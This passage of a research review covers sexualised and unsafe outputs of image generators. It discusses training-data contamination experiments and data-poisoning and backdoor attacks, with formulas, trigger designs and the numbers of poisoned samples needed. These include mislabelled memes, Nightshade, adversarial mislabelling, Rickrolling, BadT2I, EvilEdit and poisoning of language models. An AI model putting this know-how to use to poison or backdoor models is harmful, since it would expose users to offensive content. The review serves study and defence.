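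In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), sixty women and non-binary people rated 1,200 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, which its developers had trained only on images they considered safe for work. Of these images, 22% contained explicit content. Gender affected how sexualised the images looked, but it mattered less than whether the prompt described flattering, neutral or unflattering features, and the two factors interacted. Dinkar and colleagues single out images of non-binary people as more sexualised, along with images from unflattering prompts, such as one mentioning a wide nose. Comparing only women with men would have missed both findings. Half of the images came from longer descriptions written by a language model, so 22% is not the rate for short everyday prompts.

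People often use modified versions of these models, and some modifications make the disparity worse. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) prompted the ten most-downloaded checkpoints on CivitAI, a model-sharing site, with just "woman" or "man". The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. This contrast was stronger than in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, on which most of the checkpoints are based. The paper compares the images visually, using the same starting noise for every model, and reports no rates to compare with the earlier ones.

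Developers can also introduce the bias while trying to improve picture quality. Many use reward models, which score images by how much people are likely to prefer them. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave three fast generators prompts about people doing ordinary things, such as holding a phone. They searched for starting noise that produced images with higher reward-model scores, without changing the generator or the prompt. With PickScore, a reward model trained on users' choices between pictures, the share of images flagged as unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 for images of men.

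This is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of finished models, because only the optimisation changed. The team also measured the proportion of visible skin, which rose 2.3 times as much for women, so the result doesn't depend entirely on an unsafe-image classifier. Fine-tuning a generator's weights with PickScore might well have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

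Evidence about commercial generators is thinner. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, analysed portraits they made in spring 2025 with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL. Women's faces took up less of the figure than men's, and the difference varied between platforms. Emphasising the body over the face is related to objectification, but a portrait can do this without being sexual. A study of 300 AI-generated body images, described in the University of Toronto's *U of T study asks AI to generate male and female body images*, comes closer to measuring sexual objectification. It found that women were shown in revealing clothing, such as bathing suits, more often than men.

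Audits of newer systems have mostly measured the demographics of the people pictured. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, made 3,200 images with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and measured gender and skin tone. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) examined gender in pictures of hospital staff from six open models, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev. Neither study measured sexualisation. If a commercial service did show a low rate of sexualisation, it would be hard to tell whether the model itself had improved, because the company might be rewriting prompts or blocking finished images while the model kept the same associations.

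## Training runs that vary the share of unsafe images

In 2026, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same model several times on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. Larger shares led to more unsafe pictures, but only for prompts written to elicit them. Safe prompts produced an unsafe picture about 1% of the time at every share tested.

This is reassuring for people who type ordinary prompts, but less so because of how the team built its training sets.

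### Seven versions of one model

The team trained PRX, a flow-matching model whose denoiser has 1.2 billion weights, using T5-Gemma as a ready-made text encoder that stayed frozen. They sorted the training images with LlavaGuard, a classifier that several of the researchers had helped build. LlavaGuard covers nine categories, including nudity, violence, weapons, hate and self-harm. It flagged 96,000 images as unsafe, or 1.2% of the corpus.

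The team removed those images to make a 0% set, and added copies of the same 96,000 images to make the 5% and 9.6% sets. It also made three smaller sets. All seven models had the same architecture, settings and amount of training. Each model then made pictures for 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, with 1,000 aimed at each of the nine unsafe categories. The last three columns show how many of the pictures LlavaGuard flagged.

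| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | All prompts | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
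| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |

In the four large sets, the first 1.2% of unsafe images adds about four percentage points to the overall rate, while going from 5% to 9.6% adds less than one. The paper summarises this with a Hill curve, a formula that pharmacologists use for the effect of a drug dose:

$$q(p) = q_0 + \Delta q_{\max}\,\frac{p^n}{\mathrm{EC}_{50}^n + p^n}$$

Here $p$ is the unsafe share of the training data and $q$ is the unsafe share of the output. The rate at zero dose, $q_0$, is 16.6%, and $\Delta q_{\max}$, the most that contamination can add, is 10.6 points. Half of that increase occurs at a dose of $\mathrm{EC}_{50}$ = 1.2%, and $n$ = 1.16 sets the steepness of the curve. The curve fits well, but the seven runs used only four doses, and a formula with four adjustable numbers can fit almost any results at four doses. The levelling off may also be partly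 due to the repeated copies, since every unsafe picture in the 9.6% set was also in the 1.2% set.

The rise looks solid. The team repeated the 0%, 1.2% and 9.6% runs with a second random seed, and the final rates differed by at most 0.4 points. In a larger set of repeats, the 0% model ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% and the 1.2% model from 20.6% to 22.9%. Those ranges need checking, though, because for each model the first row and first column of the published table contain the same five numbers, which looks like a copying error.

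LlamaGuard, one of three other classifiers that the team tried, flagged 12.8% of the images in the "1.2%" training set. Still, all four classifiers flagged the smallest share of outputs from the 0% model and a larger share at each step up to 5%. The team could not train on illegal material, so the experiment can't show how the abuse images that Thiel found in LAION-5B affected early models.

The training images were all synthetic. Most came from FLUX, a family of generators made by Black Forest Labs, and the rest from Midjourney. Black Forest Labs filters its own training data for harmful content, according to its *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), so the unsafe images in this experiment are probably milder than those in an unfiltered web scrape.

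Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which also provided computing resources for the study, and two co-authors list an affiliation with a laboratory tied to Aleph Alpha, another AI developer. A finding that contamination doesn't affect ordinary users is convenient for a company that makes generators, though some of the paper's other findings are much less convenient. The team has made its models, pictures and labels available to researchers who want to check the findings.

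### The same 96,000 images in a smaller set

A larger share of unsafe images usually also means a larger number of them. If $N$ is the size of the training set and $p$ the unsafe share, the number of unsafe images is

$$U = Np$$

To separate the effect of the number of unsafe images, $U$, from that of their share, $p$, the team held $U$ fixed and varied $p$. The original set has $N$ = 7.94 million images, of which $p$ = 1.21% are unsafe, so $U$ = 96,000. The team then put the same 96,000 images into a set of only 1 million, which raised $p$ to 9.6%. The share of unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, almost exactly the same as with the 8.64-million-image set that had the same $p$.

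When the training set shrank from 7.94 million images to 1 million, with the unsafe share $p$ held at 1.2%, the number of unsafe images fell from 96,000 to 12,100, but the rate of unsafe outputs barely changed. At 100,000 images, the rate rose to 23.5%, with only 1,200 unsafe images in the set. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that such a small set is not varied enough to train a good model.

The two sets with 96,000 unsafe images also differ in how often training repeated each image. Every model trained for the same number of steps, enough to process 25.6 million images counting repeats. Training therefore used each unsafe image about three times with the large set and about 26 times with the small one. The extra unsafe outputs could come from this repetition.

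The revised version of the paper adds a run to check this. The team trained a model on a set with 0.6% unsafe images for twice the usual time, which doubled its exposure to them without changing their share. The unsafe rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, while doubling the share at the usual length of training added 1.6 points. This is decent evidence that the share matters more than the exposure, but it comes from one run that only doubled the exposure, and the comparison it is meant to support involves a factor of eight.

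A filter that catches a given fraction of unsafe images should therefore help about as much with 8 million images as with 1 million. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality, with an FID of 28.1 for the 0% model and 27.9 for the 1.2% model.

The same arithmetic doesn't apply to planting a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding documents that taught them to write gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

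The two results are compatible. A rare trigger appears almost only in the poisoned documents, so adding clean text does little to change what the model learns about it. Contamination involves common words and subjects, so safe images of them can counteract the unsafe ones. Souly and colleagues tested text models, so their number shouldn't be applied to image generators, but a tiny share of bad data doesn't prove that a model is safe from a deliberate attack.

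### Why the safe prompts stayed safe

Of the 1,000 safe prompts, 12 produced a flagged picture with the 0% model and 5 with the large 9.6% model. The pooled rate for the two 9.6% runs is 1%. The measured effect of contamination therefore comes entirely from the 9,000 adversarial prompts. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the remaining 1% to classifier error. This is plausible, but a test with 1,000 prompts per model could easily miss a real increase of half a percentage point.

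The captions probably explain much of this. Google's Gemini wrote the captions for the Midjourney images, and the largest source, 6 million FLUX pictures, also had elaborate captions. When a caption accurately describes an unsafe picture, the model learns to produce such pictures in response to words that describe them, and a safe prompt doesn't contain those words.

Birhane's audits suggest that LAION's alt-text captions, by contrast, often pair ordinary words for women with pornography. The experiment varied how many unsafe images the model saw but not how well their captions matched them. Even when the team trained a model on real web photographs, it used captions written by Gemini. So the flat 1% is good evidence that accurately captioned unsafe images don't affect what safe prompts produce, but it is little evidence about unsafe images with innocent captions. Attackers can create that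 mismatch on purpose, as Wu and colleagues did.

The 17-fold amplification that Friedrich and colleagues report is a poor measure of contamination's effect. They divide 20.6% unsafe outputs by 1.2% unsafe training images, but the model trained on no flagged images still had a rate of 16.6%, so contamination accounts for only about 4 of the 20.6 points. The same division gives a factor of less than 3 for the 9.6% set and is undefined for the 0% set. The factor also depends on the researchers' choice of prompts. With the safe prompts alone, 1.2% unsafe training images led to 0.9% unsafe outputs, which is no amplification.

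### The unsafe pictures that remain at zero

A model that has seen no flagged images still produces many of them, and one reason may be that LlavaGuard missed some in the training set. When the team rebuilt the set using only images that all four classifiers considered safe, discarding another 14.7% of it, the share of generated images that were flagged fell from 16.6% to 13.6%.

The paper argues that missed images can't explain the floor, because a majority of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the original 0% set. That seems slightly too strong. In the main experiment, 1.2% contamination added four points, so 1% of missed images could well account for the three points that the stricter filter removed, though not for the remaining 13.6%.

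The rate was higher, at 23.1%, after training on 1.49 million real photographs that LlavaGuard had classified as safe, so synthetic training images don't explain the unsafe outputs either. The smaller size of that set probably doesn't explain the higher rate, since a synthetic set of half the size gave 15.3%. But the team trained on real photographs only at 0% contamination, so nobody knows whether the dose-response curve looks the same for them.

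The text encoder matters more. Replacing T5-Gemma with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained to forget unsafe concepts, lowered the floor by 42%, to 9.6%. Ordinary CLIP, which is a fairer comparison because it has the same architecture as SafeCLIP, gave 14.7%. Relative to that figure, the safety training lowered the floor by about a third. With every encoder, raising contamination from 0% to 1.2% still added between three and four points.

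In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues blamed the floor on the text encoder. They have since changed their minds, partly because of another test. They averaged the embeddings of 400 unsafe prompts and of 400 safe ones, took the difference as an "unsafe direction", and removed that direction from the encoder's output. The unsafe rate went from 15.6% to 16.8%, a change within the margin of error. The encoder could still carry unsafe meaning in a more complicated form, which this test would miss.

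They currently think the denoiser can assemble unsafe pictures from harmless parts. A model that has learned from separate pictures what people, knives and red liquid look like may be able to combine them when prompted to. This would fit another of their results, in which 40% of the prompts produced an unsafe picture from some starting noise and a safe one from other noise, while only 2% always produced an unsafe one.

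However, this argument by elimination doesn't rule out classifier error. A quarter of the way through training, LlavaGuard flagged 33.5% of the 0% model's pictures, twice as many as at the end. The early pictures were probably malformed, and LlavaGuard misclassified some of them as showing injuries or nudity. The finished model may still produce a fair number of such pictures. The floor is 9.2% rather than 16.6% according to two of the other classifiers, and a few hundred human ratings would help show how many of the flagged pictures are actually unsafe.

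### Nudity responds most

The share of unsafe training images correlated most strongly with outputs containing nudity and sexual content, while its correlations with hate and self-harm outputs were not significant. The table gives each category's share of the original 96,000 unsafe images and the percentage of all outputs that LlavaGuard placed in that category.

| Category | Share of unsafe training images | Outputs at 0% | Outputs at 1.2% | Outputs at 9.6% |
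|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

The comparison between 0% and 1.2% is the cleanest, because the team changed the mix of categories when it added copies to reach the larger shares. Nudity accounts for 1.8 of the four points in that step. Weapons and drugs contribute 0.8, despite having more training images. A plausible reason is that a model needs training images of naked bodies to draw them well, whereas it can learn what a gun or a bottle looks like from pictures that no classifier would flag. Developers who can filter only one category should probably start with nudity, which many already do.

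### Fine-tuning on safe images undoes much of the benefit

Friedrich and colleagues then fine-tuned all seven models on Alchemist, a collection of about 3,000 attractive images that all four classifiers labeled safe. The share of unsafe outputs rose in every model. In the 0% model it rose 8.7 percentage points, from 16.6% to 25.3%, which is about the 5% model's share before fine-tuning. In the other large models it rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points. Clean pretraining still helped, but the gap between the 0% and 9.6% models shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9.

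This fine-tuning was extremely long, at about 1,600 passes through the same few thousand pictures. On the SafeCLIP model, the same schedule degraded the pictures into artefacts that set off the classifier, so the team repeated the test with a twentieth of the steps. The share of pictures flagged as unsafe again rose by 8.7 points for the model with T5-Gemma, and it rose from 9.2% to 18.6% for the one with SafeCLIP. Overtraining evidently doesn't explain the whole effect, though artefacts may still contribute.

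The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on beautiful pictures makes the model more capable and realistic, so it follows unsafe prompts more successfully. They see a similar pattern in 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026, whose unsafe rate on the same prompts rose by about six points a year. Those models differ in many ways, so the trend is weak support for this explanation.

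Another possibility is that a preference for attractive pictures itself favours sexualised ones. In the PickScore experiment by Abdel Magid and colleagues, the share of flagged pictures rose by as much as 25 points with one generator. However, Alchemist's pictures were all safe, and nobody has tested whether training a model on them has the same effect.

Later training can also make a model safer if that is its purpose. Black Forest Labs (2026) says that its targeted post-training reduces "vulnerabilities" by 77–98% before release. This is the company's figure for its own models and concerns the most serious kinds of misuse, so it isn't comparable with the rates above.

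Friedrich and colleagues report the fine-tuning results for safe and adversarial prompts together. Tripling the rate for safe prompts would have added only 0.2 points to the total, so these figures can't show whether fine-tuning leaves ordinary users worse off.

### Does the 1% hold for prompts about people?

A rate of 1% is hard to reconcile with the much higher rates other researchers have found for neutral prompts about people. In experiments by Wolfe's team, a classifier flagged up to 42% of Stable Diffusion's pictures for a single neutral prompt. Dinkar and colleagues reported explicit content in 22% of their images.

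The prompts are very different. All of Dinkar's prompts described a person's appearance and asked for a full-length, realistic photo. The language models that lengthened half of these descriptions were also given an instruction meant to stop them from refusing. Friedrich and colleagues don't say how many of their 1,000 safe prompts involve people. If 50 did, and a fifth of those produced a sexualised picture, the overall rate would be only 1%.

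The studies also judged images by different standards. Dinkar's raters marked each picture on a six-point scale for nudity or sexualisation, and agreed with each other only moderately. Abdel Magid's team used a classifier with four levels and counted everything above "neutral". LlavaGuard labels each picture only safe or unsafe, and may well rate a picture of a woman in revealing clothes as safe when the other two methods would count it.

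So the two sets of findings are compatible. Contamination could make pictures of women more sexualised without affecting prompts about landscapes and furniture, and the change would not show up in an average over 1,000 mixed prompts. Anyone with access to the released models could test this by giving the 0% and 9.6% versions a few thousand neutral prompts about adults and comparing the results for women and men.

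## Experiments that tie everyday prompts to offensive images

In the contamination experiments, the unsafe images mostly had accurate captions, and only about 1% of safe prompts produced a flagged picture. An attacker who captions the images wrongly can have a much greater effect with far fewer images. In work presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on a handful of hateful memes captioned "a photo of a cat". The prompt "a photo of a cat" then produced pictures resembling the memes. The attack uses no hidden trigger, so it affects anyone who asks for a cat.

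### An attacker who controls fine-tuning

The attacker in this experiment fully controls fine-tuning, including the images, the captions and the length of training. A hired contractor would have this control, and so would somebody who uploads an altered model to a sharing platform. Somebody who can only post images on the web would have much less control.

The attacker wants the chosen prompt to produce the offensive picture. Every other prompt has to work normally, because a company that notices something odd won't deploy the model. Keeping the other prompts normal turned out to be much harder than producing the offensive picture.

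Wu and colleagues used four memes, including Pepe the Frog and an antisemitic caricature known as the Happy Merchant. They chose memes over pornography partly because safety classifiers miss memes more often. A real attacker would probably choose a prompt that a particular group is likely to type. The team avoided pairing the memes with such prompts and mostly targeted prompts for cats and dogs.

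To measure success, they generated 100 pictures from a prompt and calculated their average similarity to the meme:

$$S = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100}\cos\big(E(x_k),\,E(v)\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is a generated picture, $v$ is the meme, and $E$ is the image encoder of BLIP, a model that, like CLIP, matches images with text.

### Five images for one meme, twenty for all

With five mislabelled images, the pictures of "a cat" reached a similarity of 77.31% to the Happy Merchant but only 52.85% to Pepe the Frog.

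Unrelated pictures score well above zero, so these percentages are easy to misread. Using the same encoder, the team measured an average similarity of 60.49% between the unaltered model's pictures of cats and its pictures of trucks, which is higher than 52.85%. The cats and trucks were both photographs, which probably raises their score, so 60% isn't an exact baseline for a cartoon. But the low score fits the sample pictures made with five images of Pepe, where some outputs were still real cats and others were cats with a few cartoon features.

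The attack worked for all four memes with 20 images. With 50, the ears and whiskers almost disappeared, though the gains in similarity were getting smaller. Wu and colleagues suspect that some memes are easier than others because Stable Diffusion learns some visual features more readily, but they didn't investigate this.

The choice of prompt also affects how well the attack works. With five images of Pepe, the prompt "a photo of a cartoon frog" reached a similarity of 84.86%, compared with 49.32% for "a photo of a dog". The model already draws something green and cartoonish for the frog prompt, so training has less to change. However, choosing prompts this way limits which ones an attacker can corrupt.

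### Why dogs and trucks change too

The basic attack is not at all stealthy. With 20 images of the Happy Merchant, FID rose from 40.404 to 91.853, and prompts for dogs, trucks and aeroplanes also produced pictures resembling the meme. In another example, FID went from 46.80 with five images to 160.26 with 50. (The team calculated FID from only 2,000 pictures, which tends to give higher scores, so these numbers should be compared with the unaltered model's 40.404 and not with the scores of around 14 in the erasure experiments.)

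The damage spreads because the model uses the same weights for every word. Consider a single layer that multiplies a word's embedding $c$ by a matrix $W$. A training step on a mislabelled cat changes $W$ by $-\eta\, g\, c_{\text{cat}}^{\top}$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The layer's output for "dog" then changes by

$$\Delta W\, c_{\text{dog}} = -\eta\, g\,\big(c_{\text{cat}}^{\top} c_{\text{dog}}\big)$$

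The bracketed term is a number that is large when the two embeddings point in similar directions, so "dog" gets much of the change meant for "cat", and less similar words get less of it. This is only a sketch, because a real denoiser has many layers and isn't linear.

Wu and colleagues didn't compare embeddings directly. They defined the conceptual similarity of two prompts as the average similarity between the pictures that the unaltered model draws for them:

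$$S(p,q) = \frac{1}{|I_p|\,|I_q|}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\cos\big(E(x_i^{p}),\,E(x_j^{q})\big)$$

$I_p$ and $I_q$ are the two sets of 100 pictures. The less similar a prompt was to the poisoned one, the less its pictures resembled the meme. Poisoning a cat prompt also affected truck prompts, because the model treats the two subjects as similar enough, even though they seem unrelated.

The paper calls conceptual similarity the root cause, which is a strong claim for a pattern across four concepts. The prompts also shared the words "a photo of a", which may have spread some of the damage. But those words can't explain all of it, because FID also more than doubled on ordinary captions with more varied wording.

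### How a clean picture confines the damage

The team then added a single correctly captioned picture of a related concept, a dog, to the fine-tuning set. Training now had to reduce the error on both kinds of example, so it could no longer shift "cat" and "dog" together. Instead, it had to change the model's response to whatever distinguishes a cat from a dog. Trucks and aeroplanes presumably lack that distinguishing feature too, which would explain why their pictures returned to normal even without clean examples of them. The preserve list in UCE works on a similar principle, stopping an edit to one word from damaging related words.

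| Poisoned prompt (Happy Merchant, 20 images) | FID before the attack | FID after the basic attack | FID with a clean example added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a cat" | 40.404 | 91.853 | 49.375 |
| "a photo of a dog" | 40.404 | 84.680 | 49.092 |

In the second row, the clean example was a cat. For the other three memes, the clean example brought FID to within about two points of the unaltered model's score, a difference few companies would notice.

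Clean pictures of cartoon cars, a less related concept, didn't help. Similarity to the Happy Merchant stayed at 81.19% for cats and 80.16% for dogs. This is better evidence for the role of conceptual similarity than the pattern across four prompts, because here the researchers intervened and measured the effect.

Confining the damage weakens the attack slightly. The similarity score fell by 10.92% for dogs and by 5.39% for cats. The drop for dogs was enough to turn pictures resembling the meme into ordinary dogs, so the smaller drop for cats may not be negligible, although the cat prompt still produced the meme's main features. The effect also didn't depend on the exact wording of the prompt. "An image of" and "a picture of" a cat gave similarities of 80.50% and 82.05%, compared with 80.93% for the wording used in training. The attack worked about equally well on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and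 2.1.

A company that checks only a model's average quality could easily miss the poisoning. Generating a few pictures of cats would reveal it, but the company doesn't know which ordinary prompts to try.

### What later fine-tuning left in place

Companies often fine-tune a model after downloading it. Wu and colleagues tested whether this removes the effect of the poisoning by fine-tuning a poisoned model on ten pictures of a racing car from the film *Cars*. The model learned to draw the car, but the cat prompt still produced pictures with over 75% similarity to the Happy Merchant.

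Ten pictures of one car is very light fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that the attack would survive long fine-tuning on varied images. The result fits the explanation above, since cartoon cars are too unlike cats to correct what the model has learned about cats. The researchers recommend fine-tuning on the affected prompt with correct pictures once users have reported it. That would probably work, but users would have to see the offensive picture before they could report it.

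The evidence for sexual content is much weaker. The team poisoned the cat prompt with nude images and published a few randomly selected outputs. These show that the attack can work, but the team gave no success rate, so explicit pictures might appear nearly every time or only occasionally.

No people judged the outputs in any of the experiments, and a similarity score can't establish whether someone would recognise a distorted meme or be hurt by it. Every attacked prompt also named just one thing, while people often type much longer descriptions. The researchers believe that closed models such as DALL·E are vulnerable because they also turn prompts into embeddings. This seems likely if the attacker is an insider who can fine-tune those models, but the team could not test it.

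### Could an outsider do this through web data?

An outsider can't control what else is in the training set. If it contains a million correctly captioned pictures of cats, twenty mislabelled ones will probably have no effect.

Most words are less common than "cat". Nightshade (2023) describes an attack that exploits this to make a model draw the wrong thing for a chosen word. It reports that very few images in popular training sets are associated with any single concept, even counting captions with related terms, and calls this concept sparsity. In an early test, 500 to 1,000 mislabelled images were enough to corrupt a word as ordinary as "dog".

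To see why sparsity matters, suppose a dataset has 10 million image-caption pairs, and 2,000 of the captions mention an accordion. An attacker who adds 1,000 images falsely captioned as accordions has poisoned only 0.01% of the dataset but a third of the pairs that mention accordions.

According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 image-caption pairs, for about $60. The attacker would replace the images behind links listed in the dataset, leaving the new images mislabelled by the old captions. But the attacker has to accept whatever captions come with those links, and perhaps very few of them mention the intended subject, such as accordions. Developers who have hashes of the original images can also detect the replacements.

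Attackers face another obstacle with newer generators, because vision-language models write most of the training captions. If an attacker posts a hateful meme labelled "cat", the captioning model will replace that label with a description of the meme, so the image and caption match.

Adversarial mislabelling, the 2025 attack on captioning models, gets around this. The attacker alters an image in ways that people can hardly see but that make the captioning model describe something else. In one example, the model gave a picture of a statue a caption about a cat. The developer then trains on the mismatched image and caption without knowing anything is wrong.

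The researchers tested their attack by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 with different numbers of mislabelled images for each of 25 concepts. They counted a picture as a success for the attacker if a classifier didn't recognise the requested concept in it.

| Mislabelled images per concept | Pictures that failed to show the requested concept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 75 | 87% |
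| 100 | 89% |
| 125 | 95% |

The small numbers in the first column are a little misleading because the team attacked all 25 concepts together. In the last row, a quarter of the 12,500-image fine-tuning set was poisoned, which few outsiders could manage. The team also trained one model from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, with 500 mislabelled images per concept, or 2.5% of the set in total, and the failure rate was 97%. This result is more relevant to web data, but it comes from a single run on a dataset about a thousandth the size of LAION-400M.

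Microsoft's and Google's commercial captioning services wrongly described 42% and 45% of the altered images, respectively. A filter that removes pairs whose image and caption don't match caught all the mislabelled images in the basic attack, but also discarded 5% of the good ones. It caught only 6% of the mislabelled images when the attacker had prepared for it.

None of these experiments tried to produce offensive pictures. Nightshade and adversarial mislabelling replaced one harmless thing with another, and a ruined picture could count as a success. The training loss doesn't distinguish a statue from a hateful meme, so the same method would probably work with offensive images that reach the training set. Many wouldn't, because developers run safety classifiers on the images, and changing the caption doesn't hide nudity from a classifier that looks only at the picture. An outsider would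 therefore probably have more success with hateful memes than with pornography.

An outsider could plausibly make an ordinary prompt produce offensive pictures, especially if the prompt uses an uncommon word and the developer fine-tunes on a small set of images from the web. No one has demonstrated this on a large generator trained from scratch.

### Why wrong captions matter more than unsafe images

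Friedrich and colleagues put 829,000 unsafe images, counting copies, into one training set without making the model's images for safe prompts any less safe. Wu and colleagues used twenty images to make the prompt "a photo of a cat" produce offensive pictures. The results probably differ because the two experiments taught their models different links between captions and images. This is an inference, because neither team trained models on the same unsafe images with accurate captions in one run and innocent captions in another.

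Friedrich and colleagues explain the importance of the unsafe share by pointing out that training fits a model to the distribution of its data. The same reasoning applies to the data for a single caption. Suppose that $n$ training pairs with the caption "a photo of a cat" show cats and $a$ pairs with that caption show a meme. A model that fitted this data perfectly would draw the meme with probability

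$$P(\text{meme}\mid\text{"a photo of a cat"}) = \frac{a}{a+n}$$

The total number of unsafe images doesn't appear in this formula. If every unsafe image has an accurate caption, $a$ is zero for the cat caption, whether the dataset has a thousand such images or a million. The model learns to draw them in response to other words. In Wu's basic attack, the fine-tuning set had no real cats, so $n$ is zero and the formula gives a probability of 1, however small $a$ is.

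Real models retain what they learned about cats in pretraining, which is why five images of Pepe weren't enough. The damage to trucks shows that they also don't learn each caption separately, so accurately captioned unsafe images could affect innocent prompts too. In pretraining, millions of ordinary pictures probably prevent this, just as the clean picture of a dog confined the attack to cats.

The formula also helps answer whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share of the dataset. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes attacks on CLIP that pair images with the wrong text. The researchers kept the poisoned share fixed and enlarged the dataset, so the number of poisoned pairs grew with it. Success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned pairs and then levelled off, whereas it should have stayed about the same if only the share mattered. An attack on a single image reached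 its full effect with 35 poisoned pairs. These results match what Souly and colleagues found for language models.

Those results fit the formula when clean examples of the attacked association are rare. If $n$ is close to zero, the size of the rest of the dataset hardly matters. For a common word like "cat", $n$ grows with the dataset, so the attacker should need more mislabelled pairs. The 250 documents that sufficed against language models and Wu's twenty images are therefore not reliable estimates of the number needed to corrupt "cat" in a web-scale dataset.

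Fine-tuning results are also hard to compare with pretraining results. Wu's team trained a finished model on the same few images many times, with little or nothing to contradict them, and then stopped, so the last thing the model learned about cats was wrong. During pretraining, a mislabelled cat is one image among millions, and each correctly labelled cat that follows pulls the weights back a little. Fine-tuning results therefore show what a malicious contractor or uploader can do, but they probably make an outsider's job look much easier than it is.

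## Experiments with hidden triggers

Users will soon complain about the attack on cat prompts, because everyone who asks for a cat sees the result. A backdoor avoids this by producing the attacker's picture only when the input contains a trigger, so the choice of trigger largely determines who is at risk. Researchers have used both rare triggers, such as a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word, and common ones, such as a request for a bird on a branch.

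Most of the experiments put the backdoor in the text encoder, the denoiser or a module that lets users guide the generator with a picture. An attacker can also hide a backdoor in a LoRA adapter or in the code that runs the model, and can design one to survive concept erasure.

### Three early attacks

Each of the early attacks is designed to make the model generate the attacker's target when a prompt contains the trigger, without changing how it responds to other prompts.

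Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, changed only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion. They trained a copy of the encoder, $\tilde{E}$, against the original, $E$, to minimise the average of

$$d\big(E(w),\,\tilde{E}(w)\big) + \beta\, d\big(E(y_t),\,\tilde{E}(v \oplus t)\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two embeddings. The first term keeps the embedding of an ordinary prompt $w$ where it was. The second moves the embedding of a prompt $v$ with the trigger $t$ inserted to that of the attacker's hidden prompt, $y_t$. The weight $\beta$ balances the two terms.

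The trigger was usually a letter from another alphabet that looks like a Latin one, such as the Cyrillic "o". When a prompt about a boat on a lake contained one such letter, the model drew the singer Rick Astley. Putting 32 backdoors in the same encoder only slightly reduced its accuracy at matching images with labels. The researchers used only inoffensive targets, and they also used the method to map words associated with nudity to an empty prompt, a crude form of concept erasure.

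*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) describes BadT2I, an attack that trains the denoiser instead. When a prompt contained an invisible trigger character, the model added a small patch to the picture, replaced one object with another, such as a dog with a cat, or changed the style. The patches appeared 89–99% of the time, the replacement objects 66–73% and the styles 60–76%. FID on ordinary captions was 12.97 before the attack and 12.75–13.44 afterwards.

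Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, needed no training or data. They rewrote the key and value matrices in cross-attention by looking for the new matrix $W^*$ that minimises

$$\lVert W^* c_{\text{tr}} - W c_{\text{ta}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W^* - W \rVert^2$$

where $c_{\text{tr}}$ is the embedding of the trigger and $c_{\text{ta}}$ that of the target. This is nearly the same calculation as UCE, which Wang and colleagues cite as an inspiration. UCE redirects "nudity" to an empty prompt, while EvilEdit redirects "beautiful cat" to whatever the attacker wants. The edit changes 2.2% of the denoiser's weights.

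Wang's team also ran the two older attacks, with a zebra as the target:

| Attack | Part changed | Success | FID | Time to plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 16.16 | – |
| Rickrolling the Artist | Text encoder | 98.4% | 17.11 | 1 minute |
| BadT2I | Denoiser | 47.5% | 16.52 | 12 hours |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention | 100% | 16.29 | 1 second |

All three reduce average quality only slightly. None of the success rates is for unsafe pictures, though. EvilEdit's illustrations include a gun, but Wang and colleagues measured success only with zebras, which a standard classifier can recognise.

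The same rates may not hold for explicit targets. Struppek and colleagues point out that their backdoor fails if the model can't draw the target. The same should be true of EvilEdit, because it can only redirect words to things the denoiser has already learned to draw. Filtering a model's training data well should therefore give some protection against both attacks.

### Explicit pictures from a marked input image

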